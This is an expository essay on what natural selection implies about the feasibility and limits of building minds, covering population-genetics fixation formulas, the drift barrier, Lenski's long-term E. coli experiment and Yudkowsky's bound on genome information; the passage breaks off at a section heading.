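# How far natural selection can be trusted as a guide to what minds can be built

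## Two opposite lessons drawn from natural selection

Natural selection is the process by which heritable traits that help organisms survive and reproduce become more common over generations. It produced every mind known before computers, so writers on artificial intelligence (AI) have treated it as evidence about which minds engineers could build, but they draw opposite conclusions. Some hold that if such a crude process could produce minds, building them cannot be very hard. Others hold that a process that has run for so long has probably come close to what is possible.

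The feasibility argument draws the optimistic lesson. The philosopher David Chalmers (2010), in *The Singularity*, gives it two premises: evolution produced human-level intelligence, and if evolution produced it, then people can probably produce AI before long, by which he means within centuries. He reasons that evolution works without prior intelligence or forethought, so beings who have both should get there much faster. In 1976, the roboticist Hans Moravec had compared the case to flight, since birds, bats and insects showed that heavier-than-air flight was possible before anyone built an aeroplane. Carl Shulman and Nick Bostrom (2012), in *How Hard is Artificial Intelligence?*, split Chalmers's second premise into two steps. The first is that intelligence is not hard for evolutionary processes to produce, which could be false if life on Earth was lucky. The second is that a problem that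 is not hard for evolution is not extremely difficult for engineers. They point out that the second step needs support from outside biology, and that anyone confident enough in engineers would not need the evolutionary premise.

The limit argument leads to the opposite conclusion. Selection has had billions of years and, on a very rough estimate that Shulman and Bostrom take from the computer scientist Eric Baum, between 10^30 and 10^40 organisms to work on. In a large population, most small changes to an eye or an enzyme have turned up many times. If one of them had done more good than harm, its carriers would have left more descendants, and by now every member of the species would have it. So when an obvious improvement is missing, the safest guess is that it is impossible or would do more harm than good. In *The purpose of adaptation*, the evolutionary biologist Andy Gardner (2017) reports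 that biologists often calculate what an ideally adapted organism would do, and that when the real one does something quite different, they have usually misunderstood a key part of its biology. Applied to minds, the limit argument suggests that human intelligence is near a ceiling, and Bostrom and Anders Sandberg based a test for proposed brain enhancements on a version of this idea. Chalmers mentions the possibility that humans are at a limit point, or at a peak with no easy path upward, but finds neither very plausible in advance.

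Both arguments depend on how good an optimiser natural selection is, but they need opposite answers. If selection is a poor optimiser, its success with intelligence suggests that intelligence is fairly easy to find, but its failures suggest nothing about difficulty, because a poor optimiser misses plenty of easy things. If it is a very good one, its failures are evidence of difficulty, but its success no longer shows that anybody else could do the same. Someone who accepts both arguments at full strength must therefore think that selection is poor in one respect and good in another, which is coherent provided they can say which respects.

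### How selection works

The neuroscientist Romain Brette, in his series *What is computational neuroscience?*, reduces Darwin's theory to three steps: individuals vary, their offspring inherit the differences, and some variants survive and reproduce more than others. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on the risks of AI, illustrates these steps with rattlesnakes in *An Alien God* (2007). Perhaps large animals avoid treading on snakes they can hear, so a snake with a slightly better rattle lives longer and leaves more young, which inherit the rattle. Many successive improvements like this add up to an elaborate organ. Biologists define fitness as the number of surviving offspring that a carrier of a gene or trait is expected to have, relative to others in the population. A rattle that benefited only passing hikers would not increase the snake's fitness, so it would not spread.

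Chance changes populations too. The snake with the best rattle in the valley may drown before passing on its genes. Genetic drift is this kind of random change in how common a variant is. In a population of millions, such changes largely average out, but in a population of a few hundred they can outweigh a small advantage, so that useful variants disappear and slightly harmful ones spread.

In 1932 the geneticist Sewall Wright pictured evolution as movement across a landscape in which height stands for a population's average fitness. Selection pushes the population uphill, but as the philosopher of biology Jonathan Birch explains in *Natural selection and the maximization of fitness*, it may end up on a minor peak, separated from a higher one by a valley of lower fitness. A minor peak is a local optimum, a design that no small change improves although a distant design would be better. Engineers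 can cross the valley because they can redesign several parts at once or accept a bad prototype on the way to a better model. Selection has no foresight, so a mutation that blinds an animal today disappears with the animal, even if later mutations might have built on it. Yudkowsky uses this to explain why vertebrates still have their retinas the wrong way round.

Creationists have long made a similar-sounding complaint, that nobody could assemble a watch by shaking its parts in a box. Yudkowsky answered them in 2007 by describing how complicated machinery accumulates. Gene A is useful alone and spreads until every member of the species carries it. Gene B, useful only alongside A, can then spread too. Next, a new version of A appears that relies on B, and after a few more rounds the machine fails if any one part is missing, although every earlier stage worked. Yudkowsky objected just as firmly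 to admirers of nature's wisdom, arguing that biologists know fairly exactly what evolution can do and that praise beyond that point is inaccurate. He was impressed instead that a process nobody had designed or tuned produced any designs at all.

### In what sense selection optimises

An optimisation process reliably produces outcomes that rank high on some criterion and would be very unlikely by chance. Yudkowsky's example in *Optimization and the Intelligence Explosion* is a car. Almost any random arrangement of a car's atoms would be useless for transport, so a process that produces cars must be hitting a very small target in a very large space. He counts human design and natural selection as optimisation processes, but admits that the description is approximate, since neither follows a consistent set of preferences.

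Brette thinks the approximation is a bad one for whole organisms, because the criterion does not exist before the process begins. The colour vision of bees and the colours of the flowers they visit suit each other, and each changed as the other did. Brette argues that survival and reproduction, even if they were the criterion all along, cannot explain why people talk and nematode worms do not, because they are the same criterion for every species. The label may be too generous in another way. *Natural Induction* (2024) points out that if adaptation were only climbing to the nearest peak, a ball rolling down a hill would count as adapting. Selection would differ from the ball only in moving through the space of possible organisms.

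Population geneticists have argued over a mathematical version of the question since Ronald Fisher published his "fundamental theorem of natural selection" in 1930. Gardner derives it as follows. Let *w* be an individual's relative fitness and *g* the heritable part of some trait. In one generation, selection changes the average of *g* by cov(*w*, *g*), the covariance of *w* and *g*. If the trait is fitness itself, then *w* = *g* + *e*, where *e* is the part due to the environment, uncorrelated with *g*. The covariance then reduces to var(*g*), the genetic variance in fitness. A variance is never negative, so the part of the change due to selection never lowers average fitness.

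The total change can still be downward. Gardner's example is selfishness. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a selfless individual leaves 5 − 3*p* offspring and a selfish one 6 − 3*p*, where *p* is the share of selfish individuals. A selfish individual always leaves one more offspring, so selfishness spreads until everyone is selfish. As it spreads, the average number of offspring, 5 − 2*p*, falls from 5 to 3. Fisher's theorem still holds, because he assigned the loss to a "deterioration of the environment", which here means the other members of the population.

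Average fitness can fall even when a variant's fitness does not depend on how common it is. Birch cites a 1964 model by the statistician Patrick Moran, with two genes and no force except selection. Sexual reproduction reshuffles the parents' genes (recombination), so a gene that did well in a parent's combination may do badly in the child's. Wright's picture of average fitness climbing steadily holds in models with a single gene, random mating and a few further restrictions.

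Gardner nevertheless takes the theorem as the formal basis for saying that organisms look designed to maximise their fitness. Samir Okasha argues in *Wright's Adaptive Landscape, Fisher's Fundamental Theorem* that the theorem supports only a weak sense of optimising, because it depends on a very particular notion of a constant environment. Birch concludes that biologists should give up on a universal principle, look for principles that hold under stated conditions, and then show that a given trait evolved under those conditions.

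Birch's advice applies well to both arguments, but it matters more for the limit argument. The feasibility argument depends only on the historical fact that a process without foresight produced intelligence, whether or not it was maximising anything. The limit argument depends on selection having found an improvement and kept it. Birch writes in *The inclusive fitness controversy* that selection's ability to produce cumulative improvement depends on, among other things, the stability of the environment, the strength of drift and the genetics of the trait. Anyone who uses the limit argument therefore has to make the case trait by trait.

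### Four questions about strength

People who call natural selection weak or strong may be referring to any of four things: how fast it searches, which designs it can reach, how refined its products are, or whether it was selecting for the trait we are interested in.

There is little dispute that natural selection is slow. Yudkowsky, who in 2007 quantified how a single mutation spreads, says that selection needs hundreds of generations to do anything and millions of years to produce a complex new design, while a programmer can design a machine with a hundred interdependent parts in an afternoon.

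Nesov, Yudkowsky and Grognor, in *Stupidity of Evolution*, list two separate limits on evolution: it can reach only a small region of the possible designs, and it moves slowly within that region. More time makes up for slowness but does not help a population cross a deep fitness valley. Reach also depends on what mutations do to a body. Brette observes that randomly flipping one per cent of the bits in a working computer program will almost certainly break it, whereas many random changes to a genome leave an animal that works, sometimes a better one. He infers that genes steer a self-regulating process of growth rather than specify the body part by part. If he is right, selection's reach depends heavily on how organisms develop, and one cannot work it out from the three steps of Darwin's theory alone.

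A slow search can still produce a highly refined result. Brette doubts that whole organisms are optimal, but he accepts that some of their parts are optimal or nearly so, including blood vessels. Two simple criteria, a large surface of contact and a low resistance to flow, account for the angles and diameters at which vessels branch. Slowness did no harm here, because the physics of blood flow has stayed the same for hundreds of millions of years and a vessel can widen or narrow by tiny amounts. Suppose that a diameter starts 20% away from the ideal and that selection removes a hundredth of the remaining error every thousand generations. After half a million generations the error is about 0.13%, so an engineer who calculated the ideal diameter in an afternoon could barely improve on the evolved one. Real selection would stall once the remaining gain became too small to outweigh drift.

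The last question is what selection favors. In *An Alien God* Yudkowsky describes old elephants, which starve after their last set of teeth falls out. A painless death would not harm the species, but an elephant at that age will have no more calves either way, so a gene for an easier death has no advantage. The absence of painless death among elephants is therefore no evidence of how hard it would be to arrange. Shulman and Bostrom make a related point about intelligence. A better brain may use more energy and take longer to mature, and in a deadly environment an animal may not live long enough to benefit from extra learning. Much of selection also acts on other traits, such as immune defenses against parasites that keep evolving in response.

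Once the two questions are separated, the arguments conflict less than they seemed to. Natural selection searches slowly, can reach only a narrow range of designs, and selects for something other than intelligence. Engineers need not share these handicaps, which supports the feasibility argument. The limit argument relies on selection's refinement of existing designs, and it is strongest where small steps lead towards an improvement, selection favoured that improvement, and the demand stayed the same for a long time. Blood vessels meet all three conditions, but it is much less clear whether the human brain does.

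### The dispute over adaptationism

Biologists were arguing about the power of natural selection long before anyone applied it to AI. In the best-known attack, *The Spandrels of San Marco and the Panglossian Paradigm* (1979), Stephen Jay Gould and Richard Lewontin accused their colleagues in England and the United States of a faith in selection as an optimising agent. Adaptationists, they said, divide an organism into separate traits and propose a story about the usefulness of each. If a trait looks imperfect, they blame a trade-off with another useful trait, so even the imperfection is explained by adaptation. Spandrels are the tapering spaces between the arches that hold up the dome of St Mark's in Venice. Any dome set on arches creates such spaces, but mosaics fill these so well that a visitor might think the architect wanted the spaces for the mosaics. Gould and Lewontin thought that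 many traits of organisms are similar by-products and, as the Embryo Project Encyclopedia summarises their view, that limits on how organisms develop and on how one species can evolve from another are central to explaining traits. Gould later stressed in *The Pattern of Life's History* that they never meant to deny natural selection, only the claim that it explains everything about the form of organisms.

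Gardner replies that such critics mistake a method for a hypothesis. He agrees that observation trivially refutes the idea of perfectly optimal organisms. Biologists assume optimality anyway because the assumption yields predictions, and they learn something when those predictions fail, whereas the statement that organisms may be badly adapted predicts nothing in particular. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy distinguishes empirical adaptationism, a claim about how much selection has shaped most traits; explanatory adaptationism, which holds that adaptation is the main thing biologists should explain; and methodological adaptationism, the working habit that Gardner defends.

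The limit argument requires the empirical claim, at least for the trait in question, and the method's usefulness is only indirect evidence for that claim. Gardner's remark that a failed prediction usually exposes a gap in the biologists' knowledge also supports it, although he offers this as a practitioner's judgement, without a tally of cases. Even the empirical claim is modest: most traits are *locally* optimal, meaning better than any alternative that would not require "redefining" the organism. Someone who hopes to raise human intelligence by altering a few genes is looking for an alternative within that range, and so has reason to worry. An engineer who builds a mind out of silicon has already redefined the organism, and would need some other reason, perhaps from physics, to expect a ceiling in the same place.

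## How long one helpful mutation takes to spread

In *Evolutions Are Stupid (But Work Anyway)*, a blog post of 3 November 2007, Yudkowsky estimated how slowly natural selection works. He argued that selection, unlike a human brain, is simple enough for biologists to calculate how inefficient it is. He wrote "evolutions" in the plural because species evolve separately, often at one another's expense. His calculation uses two formulas from population genetics for a helpful mutation that has just appeared in one individual. The first gives the chance that the mutation will reach fixation, meaning that every member of the population carries it. The second gives the number of generations this takes when it happens.

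### Why most helpful mutations disappear

The selection coefficient, *s*, measures a mutation's advantage. If carriers have on average 1.03 times as many children as non-carriers, then *s* = 0.03. The first formula is

probability of fixation = 2*s*

so a mutation with a 3% advantage, which Yudkowsky considers large, has a 6% chance of spreading to everyone and a 94% chance of dying out.

The chance is so low because the mutation starts out in a single body. Suppose the number of copies a carrier passes on varies at random around an average of 1.03, following the Poisson distribution that Park, Simon and Krug (2009) use for numbers of offspring in *The speed of evolution in large asexual populations*. The chance of passing on no copies is then e^−1.03, or 36%, only slightly below the 37% it would be without the advantage. So more than a third of these helpful mutations vanish in the first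 generation.

Let *P* be the chance that the line of copies survives for good. The line dies out only if the line of every copy in the next generation dies out, which for a Poisson distribution means 1 − *P* = e^−(1+*s*)*P*. When *s* is small, replacing the exponential with the first terms of its series gives *sP* ≈ *P*²/2, and so *P* ≈ 2*s*. For *s* = 0.03, the exact solution is 5.8%, and once a hundred copies exist, the chance that all their lines die out is only about 0.3%. Population size does not appear in the formula because a hundred carriers are about equally safe in a population of 100,000 or a million.

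A mutation that dies out can happen again, but usually not soon. Yudkowsky assumes a population of a million and a copying error rate of 10^−8 per base per generation. The same mutation then occurs once every hundred generations on average, each time with the same 6% chance of spreading. The average wait for one that succeeds is therefore about 1,700 generations, nearly twice as long as it then takes to spread.

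### Why the survivors take so long

The second formula, for a population of *N* individuals, is

generations to fixation = 2 ln(*N*) / *s*

where ln is the natural logarithm. A mutation that has survived its risky start grows like money at compound interest. In each generation the ratio of carriers to non-carriers rises by a factor of 1 + *s*. It begins at roughly 1 to *N*, and when a single non-carrier is left it stands at roughly *N* to 1, so it has to grow *N*² times over. After *t* generations it has grown by (1 + *s*)^*t*, which is close to e^*st*. Setting this equal to *N*² and taking logarithms gives *t* = 2 ln(*N*)/*s*.

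For *s* = 0.03 and a population of 100,000, the result is 768 generations. In a population of 500,000, the mutation takes 875 generations to spread, because multiplying the population by five adds little to its logarithm. The size of the advantage matters far more. With *s* = 0.01 and a million individuals, Yudkowsky's estimate for humans in hunter-gatherer times, the formula gives 2,763 generations, or about 69,000 years at 25 years per generation.

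Yudkowsky compares this with a market economy. An investor who earns 20% a year can quickly borrow more capital, and competitors will copy the business, whereas a gene can spread only through its carriers' descendants. He likens this to Henry Ford having to build one car, sell it, buy the parts for 1.01 cars, and repeat this until he had a million.

### Genes that depend on other genes

Most organs depend on many genes working together, which makes a helpful mutation even less likely to spread. A gene that works only with another gene gives little advantage while the other is rare. Yudkowsky supposes that gene B gives a 5% advantage, but only to individuals who also have gene A. If 1% of the population has A, then B helps one carrier in a hundred, so its average advantage is 0.05% and its chance of fixation is 0.1%. If everyone already had A, B's chance of fixation would be 10%.

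Complex adaptations therefore evolve roughly one gene after another. At about a thousand generations per gene, Yudkowsky puts the total at several million years.

A reader asked whether a gene has to reach every individual before the next one can start to spread. Yudkowsky agreed that the stages could overlap, because selection for B would be strong once half the population had A, but he did not know offhand how long A would take to get that far. By the derivation above, it would take 384 generations, half of the 768 needed to spread fully, because the ratio of carriers to non-carriers only has to grow by a factor of *N* to reach 1 to 1, instead of *N*². If every gene in a long chain started to spread when the one before it was halfway, the whole chain would take about half the time. That could reduce four million years to two million, which is still very slow by an engineer's standards.

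The programmer in Yudkowsky's comparison, who designs a hundred interdependent parts in an afternoon, does not have to proceed in this order. She can write one part in anticipation of another she will write an hour later. She can change several parts together, learn from a single failed test, and guess where a fault is before she edits anything. She can then post the code online for others to use the same day. Yudkowsky admits that nobody fully understands how brains design things this way. He also grants that some products of evolution still surpass human technology, since engineers cannot build a self-replicating machine the size of a butterfly, but he thinks the balance is shifting quickly.

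The comparison slightly overstates what the programmer does in an afternoon, because she relies on decades of other people's work on languages and hardware. Some programmers trust trial and error more than Yudkowsky does. Linus Torvalds, who created the Linux operating system, warned that nobody should expect to out-design "ruthless massively parallel trial-and-error with a feedback cycle", in a remark Simon Willison quoted on his weblog in December 2007. A commenter on Yudkowsky's post similarly argued that 768 rounds of testing are manageable if each round takes little time or effort. In nature each round takes a generation, so this argument applies better to trial and error on computers than to natural selection.

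### What the formulas leave out

Both formulas are approximations, and the formula for the chance of fixation gives nonsense when the advantage is large. At *s* = 0.6 it gives a probability of 120%. A commenter on a later rerun of the post, *Seq rerun: evolutions are stupid but work anyways*, supplied a fuller version:

probability of fixation = (1 − e^−2*s*) / (1 − e^−4*Ns*)

This gives 70% for the same mutation in a large population. When *s* is small and *N* is large, the numerator is close to 2*s* and the denominator is close to 1, so the result is close to that of the simple formula. The simple formula also assumes that the population stays the same size and that one copy of the gene is enough to produce the benefit. A mutation is more likely to spread if the population is growing, and less likely if it takes two copies to produce the benefit. These corrections do little to weaken Yudkowsky's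 case, because mutations with huge advantages are rare.

A more serious omission is that the formulas follow one gene at a time, while thousands of genes may be changing in the same population. Selection can also act on variants that are already common, which biologists call standing variation. Suppose 5% of a population of 100,000 carries a variant, and a change in climate gives it a 3% advantage. The mutation has already happened, and with thousands of copies the variant is very unlikely to die out by chance. It reaches fixation in about 480 generations.

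A trait can often change substantially without any mutation reaching fixation. Suppose height depends on a hundred genes, each with a "tall" version that makes up half of all copies and gives a 1% advantage. In 20 generations, each tall version rises from 50% to about 55%. Everybody has two copies of each gene, so the average person now carries about 110 tall versions instead of 100. If the genes vary independently, the standard deviation is about seven, so average height has risen by about 1.4 standard deviations, although none of the tall versions is near fixation. By Yudkowsky's formula, any one of them would take thousands of generations to spread from a single copy.

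Calculations like this one show that selection can adjust an existing trait quickly. They apply much less to building a new mechanism, because standing variation contains only what earlier mutations have left in the population, and selection has not favored variants that are useful only in combination with a variant that is missing. Yudkowsky's post is mainly about building complex mechanisms, and his estimate of the speed is still fairly good for those.

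### Advantages too small for selection

The fuller formula also shows where selection stops working. As *s* approaches zero, the chance of fixation approaches 1/(2*N*). A population of *N* individuals has 2*N* copies of each gene, and if none is better than the others, each is equally likely to be the one from which all later copies descend. Selection can be said to favour a helpful mutation only if the mutation's chance of fixation is noticeably higher than 1/(2*N*).

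In real populations, the relevant number is the effective population size, *Ne*, which is the size of an idealised population with the same amount of drift. It is usually smaller than the head count, because some individuals leave many more descendants than others and populations occasionally crash. With *Ne* in place of *N*, selection begins to make a clear difference when *s* is around 1/(2*Ne*).

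If *Ne* is 10,000, this threshold is 0.005%, or one extra child in 20,000. A mutation with no effect has a 1 in 20,000 chance of fixation. One with a tenth of the threshold advantage has a chance of about 1 in 18,000, and one with an equally small disadvantage about 1 in 22,000, so selection has little effect on which of them spreads. With ten times the threshold advantage, the chance rises to 1 in 1,000.

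The geneticist Michael Lynch calls this limit the drift barrier. Selection can improve a trait until the next improvement would raise fitness by less than roughly 1/(2*Ne*). Beyond that point, slightly harmful mutations, which are much more common than helpful ones, arise about as fast as selection can remove them.

This weakens the limit argument for species with small populations. A species with an *Ne* of 10,000 could lack a thousand possible improvements worth 0.004% each. Selection would not reliably establish any one of them, but if their effects added up, together they would be worth 4%. An engineer who could make all thousand changes at once would then gain the 4% that selection had missed, even though the species had had plenty of time.

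### Twelve flasks of bacteria

The formulas describe idealised populations, but biologists have been able to compare them with real populations for almost four decades. On 24 February 1988 Richard Lenski, then at the University of California, Irvine, started twelve populations of the gut bacterium *Escherichia coli* in separate flasks. Every day since then, apart from interruptions for laboratory moves and the pandemic, someone has transferred 1% of each population into fresh liquid containing a little glucose. The bacteria multiply a hundredfold, or about 6.6 doublings, before the glucose runs out. At the end of the day each flask holds about 500 million cells. Researchers freeze a sample of each population every 500 generations and can later thaw it to compete against its descendants.

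Lenski planned to run his experiment on bacteria for 2,000 generations. *Return of the coli* (Barrick, 2025) reports that it had reached 82,500 by November 2025, which would take about two million years at human generation times. The bacteria do not exchange genes, as Lenski explains in *What is adaptation by natural selection?*, so new mutations are the only source of variation. Without standing variation or recombination, the experiment is a fairly clean test of the arithmetic of how one helpful mutation spreads.

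The early results fit it well. A report in the magazine Focus, *Самый длительный эксперимент в своем роде* ("The longest experiment of its kind"), relays Lenski's description of one population whose fitness rose by about 30% in its first 2,000 generations, apparently in three steps of about 10% each. Lenski's group defines fitness as a ratio of growth rates, so a strain with a fitness of 1.1 doubles 1.1 times while its rival doubles once. It leaves 2^0.1, or 1.07, times as many cells, which makes *s* about 0.07. With *N* at 500 million, 2 ln(*N*)/*s* is about 570 generations, which allows three and a half replacements in 2,000 generations if they happen one after another. Lenski's *Revisiting the Design of the Long-Term Evolution Experiment with Escherichia coli* estimates an average of about 3.7 per population over the same period, based on how fitness rose. The agreement is partly luck,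 since one replacement can begin before the last has ended. Genome sequencing later found about 7.5 mutations per population over the period, many of them helpful.

In 2024 the laboratory's manager, Alexa Morton, seems to have observed a mutation as it spread. One population had always formed white colonies on a particular test plate. At generation 80,000 Morton found one red colony among about a hundred white ones, at generation 80,500 about half were red, and at generation 80,767 all 54 were. Sequencing showed that the red colonies from generation 80,500 came from this population and not from another flask. The mutation that turned them red has no effect on fitness in the experiment, so it must have spread alongside a helpful mutation in the same cells. To go from 1% to half in 500 generations, the helpful mutation needed an advantage of about 1%, although this estimate is uncertain because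 the starting figure rests on a single red colony. With that advantage, the helpful mutation would have been spreading for about 1,500 generations before it was likely to show up on a plate of a hundred colonies.

### Competition between helpful mutations

The formula for the time to fixation assumes that only one helpful mutation is spreading through the population, but in the flasks there are always others. Park and colleagues cite experiments in which between one in ten million and one in ten thousand new bacteria carried a new helpful mutation. Each flask produces about 500 million new cells a day, so even the lowest estimate gives about 50 new helpful mutations a day. A mutation with a 3% advantage takes about 200 days to spread through the flask, and at that rate 10,000 others appear in the meantime. If only 6% of those survive their first few generations, the mutation still competes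 with several hundred others.

McDonald (2019), in *Microbial Experimental Evolution*, defines clonal interference as the slower spread of helpful mutations through a whole asexual population because lineages carrying different ones compete. Without recombination, two helpful mutations that arise in different cells can end up together only if one of them occurs again among the descendants of a cell carrying the other. Meanwhile, the weaker lineage usually dies out and its helpful mutation is lost.

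Because of clonal interference, adding individuals to a population speeds up adaptation less than one would expect. If every helpful mutation spread undisturbed, a population a hundred times larger would produce a hundred times as many and adapt a hundred times faster. Park and colleagues report that in large asexual populations the speed of adaptation instead grows roughly with the logarithm of population size. If speed were exactly proportional to that logarithm, going from a million cells to a hundred million would increase it by only a third. Competition between helpful mutations therefore removes most of the benefit of large numbers in asexual organisms, which weakens the limit argument's frequent appeal to how many organisms have ever lived.

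A better strain also does not always take over. Lenski chose a single, scarce food so that better strains would simply replace worse ones, and he and his colleagues expected that to happen. Instead, branches with different mutations often lived side by side for long periods, according to Michigan State University's *'Evolution under a microscope' going strong at MSU* (2025). In one flask, two lineages have coexisted for tens of thousands of generations, according to Michigan State University's *Evolution in Action*. One explanation is that bacteria release waste products that others can eat, so a strain may do better when it is rare. Competitors are part of a strain's environment, so that environment changes as they change, even when the researchers keep everything else constant.

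### Whether the improvement ever stops

If the environment in the flasks is nearly constant, one might expect the bacteria to reach a local optimum sooner or later and stay there. Lenski, Wiser and colleagues (2015), in *Sustained fitness gains and variability in fitness trajectories*, looked for signs of this in nine of the twelve populations. They ran more than 1,100 competitions between samples from generations 40,000, 50,000 and 60,000 and a standard strain from generation 40,000, and compared the results with two curves that an earlier study had fitted to the first 50,000 generations. One curve levels off:

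*w* = 1 + 0.7007*t* / (*t* + 4431)

Here *w* is average fitness relative to the ancestor and *t* is the number of generations. However long the experiment ran, *w* would never exceed about 1.70. The other is a power law, which slows down but has no ceiling:

*w* = (0.00515*t* + 1)^0.0950

The curve with a ceiling predicted a gain of 1.3% between generations 40,000 and 60,000, and the power law predicted 3.9%. The measured gain was 5.1%, and all nine bacterial populations improved.

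The bacteria's fitness gains are still slowing down. According to the power law, fitness rose by 46% in the first 10,000 generations and by only another 22% in the 72,500 after that. Mutations have not become rarer. *Dynamics of genetic variation in transcription factors* notes that the bacterial genomes keep changing at an almost steady rate. Lenski and colleagues attribute the slowdown to clonal interference combined with diminishing returns, the tendency of a given mutation to help less in a strain that is already fit. In a 2022 post, *The Changing Distribution of Fitness Effects*, Lenski describes a study by Alejandro Couce and colleagues that found fewer and smaller helpful mutations available as time went on. The set of genes in which these mutations could occur also changed rapidly, so an improvement in one gene seems to close off some options and open others.

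Evolution also sped up in several flasks, where mutations damaged the machinery that repairs DNA and so raised the mutation rate. These populations gained fitness faster than the rest, though no one had selected them for being good at evolving. The damage presumably spread because it happened in the same cells as the helpful mutations it made more likely.

The continuing rise fits poorly with the limit argument. The bacteria were still improving at generation 60,000, though conditions in their flask had been simple and stable throughout. Given those conditions, a biologist who examined them at generation 20,000 might have wrongly assumed that they were already as well adapted to the flask as they could be. But the gains that remained after the first 10,000 generations were modest, as one would expect of improvements within easy reach if the limit argument is right.

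### The flask that learned to eat citrate

The liquid in the flasks also contains citrate, which helps the bacteria take up iron. Citrate is a potential food, but *E. coli* normally cannot grow on it when oxygen is present. Lenski recalls wondering at the start whether the bacteria would evolve the ability to use it. He thought this might be either impossible or so easy that all twelve populations would soon do it.

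In 2003, after about 31,000 generations, one flask turned cloudier than the others because a lineage in it had begun to eat citrate and the population had grown. None of the other eleven populations had evolved this ability by generation 75,000, although the benefit was huge. The lineage used citrate poorly at first because its metabolism had always run on glucose and was bad at making the cell's building blocks from citrate.

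Zachary Blount, then a graduate student in Lenski's laboratory, used the frozen samples to test whether this population had been lucky with one very rare mutation. He thawed bacteria from many points in its history and let them evolve again. If the mutation had been equally rare throughout, samples from every period should have been equally likely to produce citrate-eaters. Blount and his colleagues reported in 2008 that the ancestor and the early samples produced none, while samples from about generation 20,000 onwards produced some. Evidently at least one earlier mutation had made eating citrate possible, long before any cell could do it. The case resembles Yudkowsky's two genes, where B is worthless until A is present, except that here the ability that the earlier mutation later made possible cannot be the reason it spread.

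A minority of cells that could not eat citrate survived alongside those that could for over 10,000 generations, then died out. To find out why, the laboratory restarted 20 populations from each of two earlier points, but the minority survived in all of them. Lenski suspects that an accident caused the original extinction, such as a change in water quality or soap left in a flask.

The bacteria in the twelfth flask evolved to eat citrate and benefited from it. Someone who had seen only the other eleven flasks could reasonably have used the limit argument to conclude that *E. coli* could not evolve this ability, or that it would do more harm than good, because hundreds of millions of cells in each flask had lived surrounded by uneaten citrate for 75,000 generations. A defender of the limit argument could answer that 75,000 generations is a short time in the history of a species. But *E. coli*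 as a species has not evolved the ability either, apart from a few wild strains that apparently acquired the genes from other bacteria, although it is unclear how useful citrate would be to it outside the laboratory.

### Speed and quality

These experiments measure fitness by competition in a shared flask, which is not the same as measuring how well a bacterium works. *The stagnation paradox* points out that a fitter strain does not necessarily grow faster than its ancestor when each is grown alone. It cites a finding from Lenski's experiment that the evolved populations, grown separately, produce fewer but larger cells than the ancestor. The *s* in Yudkowsky's formulas also compares carriers of a mutation with their competitors, so carriers may gain their advantage by using food more efficiently or by taking it from their neighbours.

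The arithmetic therefore supports Yudkowsky's claim about speed, at least for mechanisms whose parts depend on one another, but we cannot use it to determine how good those mechanisms eventually become. Determining whether an animal's eyes or muscles are close to the best possible requires measuring them against the physical limits set by optics or mechanics.

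## How much information selection can add in a generation

Many mutations can spread through a species at once, so the species can improve faster than any single mutation spreads. Several theorists have therefore tried to put an upper bound on how much selection can improve a whole genome in one generation. They measure the improvement in bits, where one bit is the information needed to answer a yes-or-no question whose two answers were equally likely. A low bound would weaken the limit argument, because if selection adds little in each generation and copying errors destroy some of it, a species might stop accumulating improvements long before it ran out of time.

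### One bit per generation

In 1961 the geneticist Motoo Kimura proposed measuring genetic information by how unlikely it would be to arise by chance. Suppose that one in 1,024 members of a population carries a helpful variant, and that selection spreads it to everyone. The chance that a randomly chosen member carries the variant has risen from 1 in 1,024 to certainty. Since 1,024 is 2^10, the population has gained 10 bits, one for each time the variant's share doubled. The share can double in one generation only if carriers leave twice as many surviving offspring as the average individual. If a population doubles through births and then loses half its members before they breed, selection can at most double the variant's share, which illustrates why Kimura put the maximum at one bit per generation.

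In 1995, Robert Worden extended the idea from genes to bodies and behaviour. In *A Speed Limit for Evolution*, a postscript to his earlier paper of the same name, Worden (2022) uses two examples to explain his measure, which he calls genetic information in the phenotype. If half of one species has blue eyes and half brown, while all of another species has blue eyes, the second species has one more bit of this information. It also has one more bit if its members weigh 50 kg give or take 5 kg, while those of the first species weigh 50 kg give or take 10 kg.

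Worden's limit depends on how many offspring a species can afford to lose. If each pair has *n* offspring and the population stays the same size, two of them survive on average, and information grows in the long run by at most about

log₂(*n*/2) bits per generation

With four offspring per pair, the limit is one bit per generation, and with sixteen it is three. The species has to divide this total among all its traits, including the brain, the immune system and the limbs. A species can briefly exceed the limit by recovering something it has lost. For example, if a single gene had switched off eye development in moles while the other genes for eyes survived, descendants that returned to the light could regain this complex organ within a few generations.

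Worden found the limit easy to prove for asexual reproduction without mutations. He spent most of the 1995 paper arguing that it also holds for sexual reproduction and finite populations, but he concedes that this argument was not rigorous.

### The 25-megabyte genome

Yudkowsky (2007), in *Natural Selection's Speed Limit and Complexity Bound*, used the one-bit limit to argue that selection's work stopped accumulating long ago. He was answering the objection that selection, though slow, has had 3.85 billion years, so its accumulated work might still surpass anything people can do.

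He put selection among mammals at roughly one bit per generation, since many mammals have more than four offspring but chance decides some of the deaths. He then added a principle biologists sum up as "one mutation, one death". In a stable population, selection must remove harmful mutations as fast as copying errors introduce them. A severe mutation kills the first embryo that has it. A mutation that kills one carrier in 10,000 may spread to about 10,000 individuals before it kills one of them. Either way, each mutation leads to one death on average, so keeping a minor gene intact takes as much selection as keeping a vital one intact.

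Mammals miscopy about one base in 10^8 per generation, so a genome with 10^8 meaningful bases picks up about one harmful mutation each time it is copied. On this reasoning, removing that mutation uses up all the selection available to mammals. Each base holds two bits, so Yudkowsky concluded that the meaningful part of the human genome could hold at most 25 megabytes, compared with 750 megabytes for the whole genome of 3 billion bases. He inferred that nearly all the DNA that looks like junk is junk, and that animals had reached this limit within a hundred million generations of the first multicellular organisms. He thought that selection since then had only replaced old complexity with new.

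Yudkowsky tested the argument with a short simulation in which each pair of parents had four children with randomly mixed genes, and the fitter half of the children survived. The population kept more information than his bound allowed. The programmer Wei Dai rewrote the simulation and found that the amount grew with the inverse square of the mutation rate, so a tenfold drop in the rate allowed a hundredfold increase in information. Yudkowsky noted that if this held generally, the entire human genome could be meaningful. He added a warning to the post asking readers not to cite his calculation until he understood what had gone wrong.

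He withdrew the 25-megabyte figure but not the broader claim. He still thought a gain of around one bit per generation fit the pace of evolution on Earth, and he still endorsed the arguments of the evolutionary biologist George Williams, who in 1966 had seen no reason to think mammals more complex than dinosaurs. The small number of human genes, about 25,000, also suggested to him that much of the genome does very little. These are reasons to doubt that the genome is full of information, but we cannot infer from them how much information selection could maintain.

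### One death can remove many mutations

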